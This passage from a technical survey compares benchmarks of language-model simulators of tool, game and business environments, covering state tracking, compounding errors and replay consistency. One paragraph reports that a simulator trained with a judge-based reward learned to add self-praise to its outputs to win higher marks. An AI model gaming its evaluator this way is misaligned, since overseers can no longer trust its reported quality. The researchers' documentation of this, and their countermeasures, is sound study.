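| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a program that always returned an empty list of changes would score 100 per cent there. That program would score 25 per cent on the whole benchmark, where the seven models scored between 32.5 and 42.3 per cent.

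The gap between the last two columns matters more for testing agents. Five of the models usually wrote exactly the right reply but seldom predicted everything that the call changed. In one sample, the one-time password check mentioned earlier should change five fields. Six of the seven models wrote the correct reply, but none produced the correct state. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 found the same three fields and missed the same two, one of which records that the user is now verified.

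An agent that received a correct reply would not notice that the state was wrong. Liu and colleagues report that, in samples with three or more changes, four models still replied correctly in 50 to 64 per cent of state failures. Those percentages seem to be shares of all 250 of these samples, not just the failures. The paper's more detailed tables imply that the reply was correct in at least 61 to 75 per cent of the failures, depending on the model.

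A simulator that keeps no written state would not produce such a list, so these errors do not necessarily lead to wrong replies later. It would work out the state again at the next turn and might do better. But a model that misses a side effect when given the current state and the program code is unlikely to find it later from a transcript alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 have low reply scores largely because of formatting. Where the real tool returned a structured block containing a failure flag and the message "Security not found", Claude often returned only the message. Liu and colleagues point out that this could be an advantage in practice, because a monitoring program can detect a badly formatted reply but would miss a wrong state if the reply were perfect.

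Larger models also improve much more at writing replies than at tracking state. Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 without special training. As model size increased from 4 to 27 billion parameters, the share of correct replies rose from 2.3 to 62.8 per cent, while the share of correct states fell from 35.0 to 29.5 per cent. A tester who judges simulators by how convincing their replies look could therefore choose one that tracks state less accurately.

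Models sometimes reject valid calls for reasons they have made up. In one sample, an agent submits three wildlife observations made more than eleven days apart, and the real tool accepts them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected all three as duplicates made within one minute of each other. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes, such as 38.75, were valid. In another sample, the state given to the model lists a task as in progress, and the call marks it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the call because the task was "already completed", Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it because of an unmet dependency that did not exist, and MiniMax-M2.7 could not find the task. Real task managers do return errors like these, so the models probably relied on what such software usually does instead of the data they were given.

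### Is there a state-change cliff?

Liu and colleagues call the drop in accuracy on calls that change the state the "state-change cliff", and say that predictions collapse beyond a threshold of about five changes. They later repeated the test on a larger set of 1,300 samples, with 100 for each number of changes from zero to twelve. For comparison, the last column below shows 0.65 to the power *k*, which is the chance of getting all *k* changes right if a model gets each one right 65 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

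| Changes | State correct, original set (range) | State correct, larger set (range) | Larger set, median model | 0.65 to the power *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% | 36% | 42% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% | 5% | 12% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% | 6% | 8% |
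| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% | 19% | 5% |
| 8 | 0–25% | 0–7% | 4% | 3% |

The median model's score follows the calculation closely up to four changes and falls clearly below it only at five. An all-or-nothing score declines steeply as changes are added even if the model is equally good at each one, so most of the curve can be explained without a special threshold. This is only a rough check, because the changes in one call are not really independent, but it favours a steady decline over a sudden collapse.

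Accuracy recovers at seven changes. To find out why, Liu and colleagues examined the 15 samples in the original set that had seven or more changes and that at least one model got right. In every one, the changes followed a single pattern. For example, one call blocks a property for ten consecutive days, which adds ten almost identical calendar entries. Once a model has understood the first entry, it only has to count through the dates. The password check makes half as many changes, but each one needs separate reasoning. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and it would be better to count the facts that a simulator has to work out separately.

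The original set also has very few samples of the calls with the most changes. Six of the seven models scored 25 per cent on calls with twelve changes, or one sample out of four. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some groups of calls contain only four to six samples. The larger set removes this problem, and no model scores above 10 per cent on its calls with eight or more changes.

Exact matching also penalises a model for runtime values that it could not predict, such as clock times and the identifiers generated from them. Such fields appear in 23 to 28 per cent of the state failures with three or more changes. Counting all of these failures as correct would raise the accuracy of the six models for which Liu and colleagues give counts from between 8 and 19 per cent to between 30 and 42 per cent on these samples. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that the models got everything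 else right. In the password check, ignoring the time would make only one of the seven models correct, since the other six also got other fields wrong.

The models also ran with reasoning switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem in text, but this explains little of their low accuracy. With reasoning on, accuracy on calls that change the state was still only between 19.0 and 24.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10.0 to 19.0 per cent, but no other model's accuracy changed by more than about two and a half percentage points.

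The exact accuracy figures depend heavily on the scoring, but these models do often fail to work out all the effects of a tool's code.

### Business software with hidden rules

Two studies of business software support this conclusion, using more lenient scoring. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ServiceNow, a platform on which companies manage support requests, equipment and staff accounts. Its installation has more than 4,000 rules that run automatically when data changes. In one example, assigning an employee a fourth piece of equipment lowers that employee's security clearance, which then causes the system to take away equipment the employee already had. The agent sees only that the assignment succeeded. One recorded update produced 88 separate changes in four tables.

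Gupta and colleagues had models predict such changes and scored each prediction by dividing the number of correct changes by the number of distinct changes in the predicted and real lists combined. Suppose the hotel booking makes five changes and the simulator predicts four, three of them correctly. The two lists contain six distinct changes, so the score is 3/6, or 50 per cent, whereas an exact-match score would be zero.

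Even with this partial credit, the models scored below 30 per cent. But they could not see the rules, so the test measured their knowledge of one company's configuration as much as their ability to apply it. Many errors also came from the models writing a person's name where the database stores an internal identifier.

Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, separated these causes. They invented database tables that no real product uses, supplied the relevant rules with each sample, and left timestamps and system identifiers out of the scoring. Four leading models still reached an overlap of only 38 to 42 per cent, and the overlap fell to about 10 per cent without the rules. When Nair and colleagues ignored the value and required only the right table and field, the scores rose to 58 to 62 per cent. The models therefore had trouble both finding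 what would change and working out the new values.

On the real ServiceNow tables, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 41 per cent without seeing any rules. The two tests differ in other ways, but the obvious explanation is that the model's training data included a lot about ServiceNow. This is a concern for testers who simulate a hospital's or a government's private software. The training data probably includes little about such a system, and the tester may not be able to supply the rules either.

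### Judging replies against real output

In practice, a simulator usually has a history to work from but often has no program code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* introduced AgentWorldBench, which tests models under these conditions. The benchmark contains 2,170 samples from seven domains: tool calls to online services, web search, Linux terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For phones, browsers and desktops, the simulator predicts a text description of the screen rather than an image.

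To build its test set, the Qwen Team ran five AI agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks and saved the real environment's response at every turn. From each run in the text-based domains, the team took the first turn, the last turn and three in between, then kept a random half of all the samples. The first turn tests how well a simulator works from the specification alone, and the last tests it with the longest history. The history given to the simulator always comes from the real environment.

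A judge, GPT-5.2, then compares the prediction with the real response. It gives marks from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism and completeness, and the average becomes a score out of 100. Seeing the real response makes the judge's work much easier, because it does not have to decide for itself what a terminal would have printed. It also applies different standards to different kinds of content:

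| Content | Example | What the judge requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: follows from the action and the session so far | A file that the agent wrote earlier | An exact match |
| Pre-existing: already in the environment, but never shown | The version number of an installed program | The right format and a plausible value |
| Runtime: generated at the moment of execution | A timestamp or process number | A valid format and range |

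These rules avoid the main problem with exact matching. They don't penalize a simulator for printing process number 42731 when the real number was 18204, but they do penalize it for misquoting a file that the agent created three turns earlier.

To check whether the judge, GPT-5.2, was reliable, the team had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same predictions. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they differed in how strictly they scored, with Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any individual score.

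| Domain | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B | The same model after simulator training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online services | 70.1 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| Web search | 37.3 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 37.8 |
| Terminal | 53.7 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| Software engineering | 66.3 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 68.5 |
| Average of all seven domains | 58.3 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 58.7 |

The best average score is 58.7, from a model that the team trained specifically as a simulator. Search is by far the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8. Search results depend on what is on the web that day, which neither the specification nor the history contains. A plausible prediction gets no credit for factual accuracy if it contradicts the real answer, and factual accuracy was also the weakest of the five criteria overall.

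A newer model is not always a better simulator. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.9 on online services, 15 points below Claude Opus 4.6, although it had the best score on terminals.

Because the judge evaluates only the reply, a simulator that wrote the right confirmation but got the underlying change wrong, as in the password check, would still get full marks for that turn. The mistake would lower its score only if a later sample depended on that change, and even then the benchmark supplies a correct history.

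### What training a dedicated simulator adds

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trained two models in three stages. In the first, the models were trained to predict environment responses, using more than ten million recorded interactions. The training data also included texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because simulating a hospital system, for instance, requires some medical knowledge. The team left out most turns in which the response only repeated the agent's request, since a model learns little about the environment from them. In the second stage, the models were trained on 7,094 examples of reasoning through the likely result before stating it. The third stage was reinforcement learning, with 90 per cent of the reward based on a judge's marks and the rest on program checks.

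The larger model improved from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller one, with 35 billion parameters, from 47.7 to 56.4. The larger model gained seven points on search but none on online services, where it was already close to the best.

In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised the terminal score by 14.2 points. It also raised scores by 11.8 points on search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on online services. Some of what a model learns about terminals evidently applies to other environments.

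Part of the gain might come from the model learning to get higher scores from a judge without predicting more accurately. The training reward used the same five criteria as the benchmark, and the team found the model adding self-praise to its predictions, such as a note that an operation had completed "with all fields correctly populated". To counter this, they used the program checks and separated the prediction more strictly from the rest of the output.

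A further test used programs to check whether a simulator follows special instructions, reproduces errors and stays consistent with earlier changes. Training raised the larger model's score on these checks from 60.0 to 67.1, so the improvement is not just a matter of style. On search, though, training lowered the score from 63.5 to 59.0. GPT-5.4 scored highest overall, at 72.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also beat the trained model. Both tests therefore support the claim that training improved the simulator, but only the judge's marks support the claim that it is the best available.

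Liu and colleagues tried the same idea on a much smaller scale. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples, none of them from the 167 environments in their benchmark. It got 45.3 per cent of all states right, against 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven large models, at a small fraction of the cost. Its lead comes from calls with one to four changes. It got 2 per cent right on calls with five changes and 12 per cent on calls with seven or more, where GLM-5 got 28 per cent.

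The mix of training examples mattered a great deal. When Liu and colleagues trained only on calls that change something, the model predicted states slightly better overall, with 47.5 per cent accuracy, but got every reply wrong when a call failed or changed nothing. The training data contained no error messages, so the model reported success. An agent using such a simulator would never learn that a call had failed.

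Liu and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter model in a system that generates environments automatically. With this model, 204 environments passed the system's quality check, compared with 191 when the system used large models. They warn that this evidence is partly circular, because the quality check and the training data have similar origins.

### Why the scores cannot be compared

GPT-4 scored 59.9 per cent in 2024, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.7 per cent on a different test in 2026. Models did not get worse at simulation in those two years.

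| Test | What the simulator receives | What the score measures | Best score without special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, text games | Full state and rules | Exact next state, when something changes | 59.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calls | Full state and program code | Exact next state, when something changes | 23.0%, or 24.7% with reasoning on |
| Nair and colleagues, invented business software | Relevant records and rules | Overlap between predicted and real changes | 41.8% |
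| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, seven domains | Specification and history | A judge's marks for the reply | 58.3 out of 100 |

The first two tests are the most similar in form, since both supply the full state and require an exact answer. But a typical state in the text games contains about ten objects, and the games involve none of the database identifiers or clock times that business tools generate. In the third test, the judge gives some marks to a reply with perfect format and wrong facts, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58 per cent of replies were right.

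Scores can differ between set-ups even on the same samples. Long and colleagues, who include AgentWorldBench in a wider evaluation, report averages of roughly 69 to 76, including about 69 for a model that is only given a prompt. GPT-5.4's score also varies widely with the method: 22.7 per cent on state changes in Liu and colleagues' evaluation, 58.3 from the judge in AgentWorldBench and 72.9 on the AgentWorldBench team's program checks.

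Comparing results within one test, such as two models on the same samples or one model before and after training, is much safer than comparing results across tests. A tester can't use any of these figures to predict the error rate in a particular simulated hotel. To estimate that rate, the tester would need recorded calls from real hotel software and would have to decide which mistakes matter. A wrong timestamp on a booking may be harmless, but a room that stays available after someone books it can change the result of the whole test.

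## How do errors build up over many turns?

In a rollout, unlike in a one-step test, a mistake at turn 3 is still in the history that the simulator reads at turn 12. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a model can be accurate at each step and still fail over a long run. It concludes that several remedies help but none removes the problem.

The simplest way to estimate the damage is to treat every turn as a separate chance of error. If the simulator gets each turn right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then:

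```
Pr(no error in n turns) = pⁿ
```

Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to GPT-4's best score on the text games, 59.9 per cent per step. At that rate, only about 0.6 per cent of ten-step runs would be free of errors. The professional tasks of Hu and colleagues take about 16 tool calls each. A simulator that is right on 95 per cent of calls would complete 44 per cent of 16-call runs without error. It would need to be right on about 99.3 per cent of calls for 90 per cent of runs to be error-free.

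| Accuracy per call | 10 calls | 16 calls | 50 calls | Calls before most runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 0.6% | 0.03% | about 0% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 19% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 44% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 85% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 693 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for *n*, which gives ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*), rounded up. Raising *p* from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the typical error-free run ten times longer, although a one-step test would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

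### Where the calculation misleads

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assuming that accuracy stays constant throughout the run and that the model never recovers from an error. The first assumption did not hold in their experiment. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

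To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Simulating a hotel is a different task from adding numbers, but a simulator also reads its own past output. For a simulator that replies without reasoning, *pⁿ* may well be too high.

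The formula is too pessimistic in other ways. A simulator that works out the state again at every turn can recover from an error. Suppose it goes wrong on 5 per cent of turns that follow a correct one, but returns to the right answer half the time after an error. As before, only 44 per cent of 16-turn runs contain no errors. But late in a run, about 91 per cent of replies are right (0.5 ÷ 0.55), which may or may not be good enough, depending on which replies are wrong.

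Many errors have no effect on the task. In one TextWorld game, the agent only needed a lettuce, which was in both the real fridge and the simulated one, so it didn't matter that the simulation replaced half a bag of crisps with a bell pepper.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*. They used CEO-Bench, a business simulation in which an agent runs a company, and had a model predict the company's state one step at a time, working from its own previous prediction. When they added a false fact to the starting state, that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week, the model's score fell by 8 to 14 points at every distance from one to ten steps. The drop was 8 points after one step, 13 after three and 12 after ten, so the error persisted but didn't compound. A false fact about latency, which affected none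 of the scored quantities, barely changed the score.

The same study shows how accuracy declines as the number of steps since the last real observation grows. Every prediction in the table below has the same target, and only that number varies. One model predicts one step at a time, using its own earlier predictions as input. Another receives all the actions at once and predicts only the final observation. The last row gives the results for a program that repeats the most recent real observation.

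| CEO-Bench score | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| All actions at once | 89.0 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
| Repeat the last observation | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |

Over one step, the program that predicts nothing scores nearly as well as the trained models, so a tester would need the longer runs to tell them apart. Over ten steps, the step-by-step model loses 22 points. The model that predicts everything at once loses 14 without reading any of its own predictions, presumably because the distant future is harder to predict. Feeding predictions back therefore explains only part of the step-by-step model's decline. Agent tests can't predict everything at once, because the agent needs each reply before it can choose its next action.

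*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that most benchmarks report success at only one fixed length, so testers have to guess how well an agent would do on longer runs.

### Contradiction, drift and departure

The formula also counts every error as the same kind of event. For an agent test it helps to separate three.

| | In the hotel | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | The simulator confirms booking 101, then shows room 2 as available with no cancellation in between | Comparing the replies with each other |
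| State drift | Thirty turns after the booking, the simulator again counts two free rooms, although the agent has not asked | Comparing the current facts with those that earlier turns established |
| Coherent departure | The real hotel charges for late cancellation, but the simulated one never does, and every refund agrees with that | Comparing the simulated hotel with the real one |

Drift often leads to a contradiction when the agent asks about the altered fact. If the simulator is wrong but consistent, the transcript may never show the error, however many questions the agent asks. For example, if the simulator gets a hotel's cancellation rule wrong and the specification doesn't include the rule, the error can be found only by checking with the real hotel.

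A contradiction can ruin a run quickly. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to put a lettuce on a stove in a TextWorld game. The agent finished in eight steps in the real game. In the simulated one, the first seven steps were effectively the same, but then the agent walked south from the kitchen into the living room. When it tried to go back north, the simulator replied that it couldn't go that way. When it looked around the living room, the simulator described the bedroom. The agent wandered between rooms until it reached the 50-step limit, still holding the lettuce.

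When a simulator departs from the real environment but stays consistent with itself, it has usually invented data. Li and colleagues give the example of a simulated banking service asked to list the identification codes of Japanese banks. The real service returned codes such as FCTOJPJ1XXX, while the simulator returned four made-up banks with codes such as 01234567. If the agent then used one of these codes for a transfer and the simulator accepted it, the simulator's replies would all be consistent, but the transfer would be impossible in the real service.

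A simulator can also produce different results from the same actions in different runs. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated iPhone, chose its simulator by running identical sequences of actions several times and comparing the final states. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most repeatable, at 98.6 per cent. The paper's specifications spell out the effect of every action, which must help a great deal. However, repeatability doesn't show that a simulator is accurate, since one that omits the late-cancellation charge every time is also perfectly repeatable.

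### Replaying the actions in the real environment

One way to find the errors that matter is a replay test, which ignores the wording of the replies and checks whether the agent's actions would have worked. The agent first completes a task in the simulated environment. The tester then resets the real environment to the same starting point, repeats the agent's actions in order, and checks whether the task succeeds. If the simulated hotel let the agent book room 3, which is out of service, the real hotel will refuse the booking and the replay will fail.

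Li and colleagues turn this into a number, the consistency ratio:

```
consistency ratio = success rate in replay ÷ success rate when the agent works in the real environment
```

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks in the real hotel. It then attempts all 100 in the simulated hotel, and 54 of those action sequences succeed when replayed in the real one. The ratio is 54/60, or 0.9. This calculation does not use the success rate that the simulator reports. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent happens to find better action sequences in the simulated hotel than in the real one.

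The replay can be unfairly harsh because the agent can't react to the real environment's responses. If the simulator issued booking number 101 and the real hotel issues 4417, a later `cancel_booking(101)` will fail, although an agent that had seen the real number would have used it. The test also requires a real environment, or at least the coded one that the simulator imitates, so testers who simulate a hospital because they can't access its software cannot run this test.

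### Five environments, prompted and trained

*From Word to World* (Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough use of this test so far. It covers the games ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, the online shop WebShop, and StableToolBench, a collection of calls to online services. Each has a working original to compare the simulation with.

Seven commercial models simulated each environment from a prompt, with either no examples or three. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as simulators by training them further on recorded examples. For the three games and the shop, the examples came from runs with GPT-4o as the agent, including failed ones. There were 40,000 runs for each game and 70,000 for the shop. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 single calls.

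They first measured one-step fidelity, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

| Exact matches | Best prompted model, no examples | Best prompted model, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 70.5% |
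| WebShop | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% | 77.2% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | 49.3% |

Three examples helped a lot in the games, but fine-tuning helped more, and a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters did much better than far larger commercial models. Part of that gain probably comes from matching the style, because TextWorld describes the same kitchen in many different ways and an exact match requires the right phrasing as well as the right facts. On StableToolBench, no prompted model matched a response exactly, and the overlap in words was at most 14 per cent, compared with 79 per cent after fine-tuning.

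Seven agents then worked in the fine-tuned simulators for up to 50 turns per task. StableToolBench dropped out at this point because its tasks have only one turn. These are the averages for the Qwen simulator:

| | Success in the real environment | Success reported by the simulator | Success in replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
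| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The Llama simulator gave similar ratios of 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76.

These results fit the compounding formula badly. With 70.6 per cent accuracy per step, only about 3 per cent of ten-step TextWorld runs should be free of errors, yet the replay succeeded almost as often as the real runs, so most of the simulator's errors there must have been harmless. WebShop has higher one-step accuracy than TextWorld but a far lower ratio, so a tester who chose between the two simulators by one-step accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

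WebShop is harder because the simulator's input doesn't include the shop's products, so the simulator has to invent the search results. The TextWorld simulator also lacks the full starting state, but each game has only a few rooms. When Li and colleagues began the runs with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. They report this for only one agent, but the size of the increase suggests that the simulator's problem was mostly missing information, and that it could keep track of a purchase once it had some.

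The simulators had not simply memorised their training games either. In ALFWorld, the Qwen simulator's ratio was 0.94 with new layouts and 0.96 with new types of room.

### Agents that stray from the training data

The ratios behind these averages vary widely between agents. The three strongest agents in the study (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) had ratios between 0.88 and 1.07 in the Qwen versions of the games. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, had 0.70 in SciWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. The published WebShop average of 0.67 is one average success rate divided by another, which gives more weight to agents that succeed often. The plain average of the seven agents' WebShop ratios is 0.59.

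Li and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's training data, which came from GPT-4o, a fairly capable agent. A weaker agent tries odd actions that GPT-4o seldom took, so the simulator has little data for predicting their results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, calls the result "hallucination drift" and describes it as a recurring failure when agents train in simulated worlds. The simulator's errors can favour the agent. In the simulated TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every game, but only 69 per cent of those runs succeeded when replayed in the real game.

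If the explanation is right, more varied training data should help. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 GPT-4o runs and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. With the varied data, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds at SciWorld, so this change amounts to roughly eight more successful replays in about 200 tasks. The average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91 for the four agents absent from the varied data, but fell from 0.81 to 0.79 for the agents that supplied it.

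### When the totals agree and the tasks do not

A consistency ratio compares two success totals. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks in the real hotel and succeeds at tasks 1 to 5. It then attempts the same ten in the simulated hotel, and tasks 4 to 8 succeed on replay. Both totals are five, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though only tasks 4 and 5 succeeded both times. The simulated hotel led the agent to fail tasks 1 to 3, which it had completed in the real hotel, and to complete tasks 6 to 8, which it had failed there.

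Huang and colleagues therefore use a pairwise consistency ratio, which is the share of tasks solved in the real environment that also succeed in replay. In the example it is 2/5, or 0.4. They tested it on the simulators that Li and colleagues trained, with 200 tasks each from WebShop and TextWorld. On WebShop, an agent running on Qwen3-8B solved 29 tasks in the real shop, and 24 of its simulated runs succeeded on replay, giving an ordinary ratio of 0.83. Only 10 of those 24 runs were on tasks the agent had also solved in the real shop, so the pairwise ratio is 10/29, or 0.34.

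Some of that disagreement may come from the agent. An agent that succeeds in 15 per cent of tasks is often close to both success and failure, so a harmless change of wording could change the outcome in either direction. Huang and colleagues removed random sampling from the models, but they did not measure how much the agent's results change when a real page is reworded. The agreement is still better than chance, since replay successes scattered at random over the 200 tasks would have matched only three or four of the 29.

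### Training a simulator to preserve the agent's choices

Huang and colleagues argue that a simulator should aim for replies that lead the agent to act as it would in the real environment, even if the text differs. They first showed that common measures of similarity don't detect whether a reply does this. In 100 recorded observations, they deleted either irrelevant content or the one item that the agent needed next. Word overlap with the original was 96 per cent when they deleted the needed item and 80 per cent when they deleted irrelevant content, so the measure gave a higher score to the page that made the next action impossible. GPT-4o made the same mistake when it judged the pages without knowing the next action.

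Their alternative uses a second model, the reference agent, which stays fixed during training. It reads the real reply and the simulated one, and calculates how likely it would be to take the action that the recorded agent took next. The simulator's reward is:

```
R = −| ℓ(a, simulated reply) − ℓ(a, real reply) |
```

Here *a* is the recorded next action, and ℓ is the average log-probability that the reference agent assigns to each token, or piece of a word, in that action. The highest possible reward is zero, when the action is equally likely after both replies. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so the reward falls both when a page lacks the product the agent needs and when it makes the right choice more obvious than it really was.

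The training started from the simulators of Li and colleagues and used 4,321 WebShop steps and 6,000 TextWorld steps. The table below shows how the pairwise ratios changed for the Qwen simulator of WebShop. The middle column shows a control that received the same training but with word overlap as the reward.

| Agent | Before | Word-overlap reward | Behaviour-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.483 |
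| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.424 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Individual gains are small in absolute terms, at four more tasks for Qwen3-8B and one more for Qwen3-32B. The main evidence for the method is that the ratio rose in 13 of 16 combinations across both environments, both simulators and all four agents, and fell in none. The 16 results are not independent, though, because they come from only four simulators, each of which Huang and colleagues trained once.

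Even after the new training, the WebShop simulator could not reliably reproduce the signal that ends a purchase. As a result, the four smaller agents examined for this problem reached the 50-step limit in 82 to 97 per cent of simulated runs, with or without the training, but never in the real shop. The smallest agent's real failures were mostly purchases of the wrong item, whereas nearly all of its simulated failures were timeouts. A simulated success rate can therefore be close to the real one even when the agent fails for different reasons.

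The clearest improvement was in false successes, tasks that an agent completes in the simulator but not in the real environment. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, failed all 200 TextWorld games in the real environment but won 85 (42.5 per cent) in the original simulator. After the simulator's behaviour-based training, it won only 19 (9.5 per cent). For the somewhat larger Qwen3-1.7B, false successes fell from 34.5 to 17 per cent.

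In the original simulator, the smaller model succeeded more often than the larger one, at 42.5 against 37.5 per cent, although their real success rates were 0 and 3.5 per cent. Retraining the simulator also corrected this order, with rates of 9.5 per cent for the smaller model and 19.5 per cent for the larger, but the larger model's simulated rate was still more than five times its real one.

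## Does a separate record of the state keep the world consistent?

The simulators of WebShop and TextWorld worked out the current state from the history at every turn, and sometimes got it wrong. An obvious remedy is to keep the state in a separate record, which one component updates after each action and the simulator reads before each reply. State is implicit if it exists only in the history, and explicit if the system also stores it separately. In the hotel example, an explicit record would show room 2 as booked as soon as it was booked, so thirty turns later the simulator could look the room up instead of searching the conversation for the confirmation.

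### What the history can carry on its own

In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator with implicit state that they built at Apple to produce training data for agents. For each tool call, the simulator receives the tool's description, the task, a short profile of the user, the date, and the earlier calls to the same application and their replies. In one example, an agent lists the contents of a food-delivery cart, removes the two dishes that cost more than $20, and lists the cart again. The second list has the right three dishes, and every total is correct to the cent, including tax at 8.5 per cent, a rate that appears in none of the replies.

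Calls that read something an earlier call changed, like the second look at the cart, are harder to simulate than most. A judge rated 96.0 per cent of 26,716 replies from 1,000 successful runs as valid, but only 88.7 per cent of the replies to 469 calls of this kind, so the error rate was almost three times as high. Automatic checks had already sent faulty replies back for correction, so both figures measure the simulator with that help.

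Lee and colleagues also built a version that received no history. They trained seven small models on the output of each version and tested them in two coded environments, AppWorld and OfficeBench. Models trained on output from the version with the history scored higher in all 28 comparisons, by 3.1 to 26.8 points. The history therefore supplies much of the state, but this experiment does not show whether a separate record would supply more.

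Saving old replies can't replace saving the state. SynthAgent, another system that Lee and colleagues discuss, stores the first reply to each call and returns it whenever the agent repeats the call. This makes the replies repeatable, but a repeated call to view the cart would still show the dishes that the agent had since removed.

### A private record

Baldelli and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of models with and without a record. Their models hosted Hangman and also played a patient whose hidden illness a medical student has to diagnose. Each entry in the table shows the share of 50 runs in which a model kept to a single secret when the researchers branched the conversation after four turns.

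| | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, no record | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, private record | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Hidden illness, no record | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Hidden illness, private record | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

The record was usually shorter than 100 tokens. It helped Qwen3-32B very little with the illness. That model had a strong tendency to reveal the diagnosis in conversation, which counts as a failure.

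How the model updated the record also mattered. In the runs above, a fixed procedure made the model rewrite the whole record at every turn. When Qwen3-32B could decide when to update it, its Hangman score was only 12 per cent. Rewriting the whole record did at least as well as making small edits in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. But these tasks involve a single secret, which is easy to copy. Rewriting the state of a 100-room hotel would give a model many more chances to change something by accident, so small edits might be safer there.

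### A scenario and its five fields

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal use an explicit record of the state to simulate a business with shopping and payment accounts. They call the method Proxy State-Based Evaluation. The state is a "proxy" because a language model, called the state tracker, infers it from the run, whereas a coded environment would read it from a database.

Each test starts from a scenario. In one of theirs, a customer called Sarah Cook is looking for shoes:

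| Field | Content | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| User goal | Find white running shoes in size 10 that her balance covers; add money if it is too low; buy nothing yet | User simulator, judge |
| User facts | Name, email address, shoe preferences; always adds $200 at a time | User simulator, judge |
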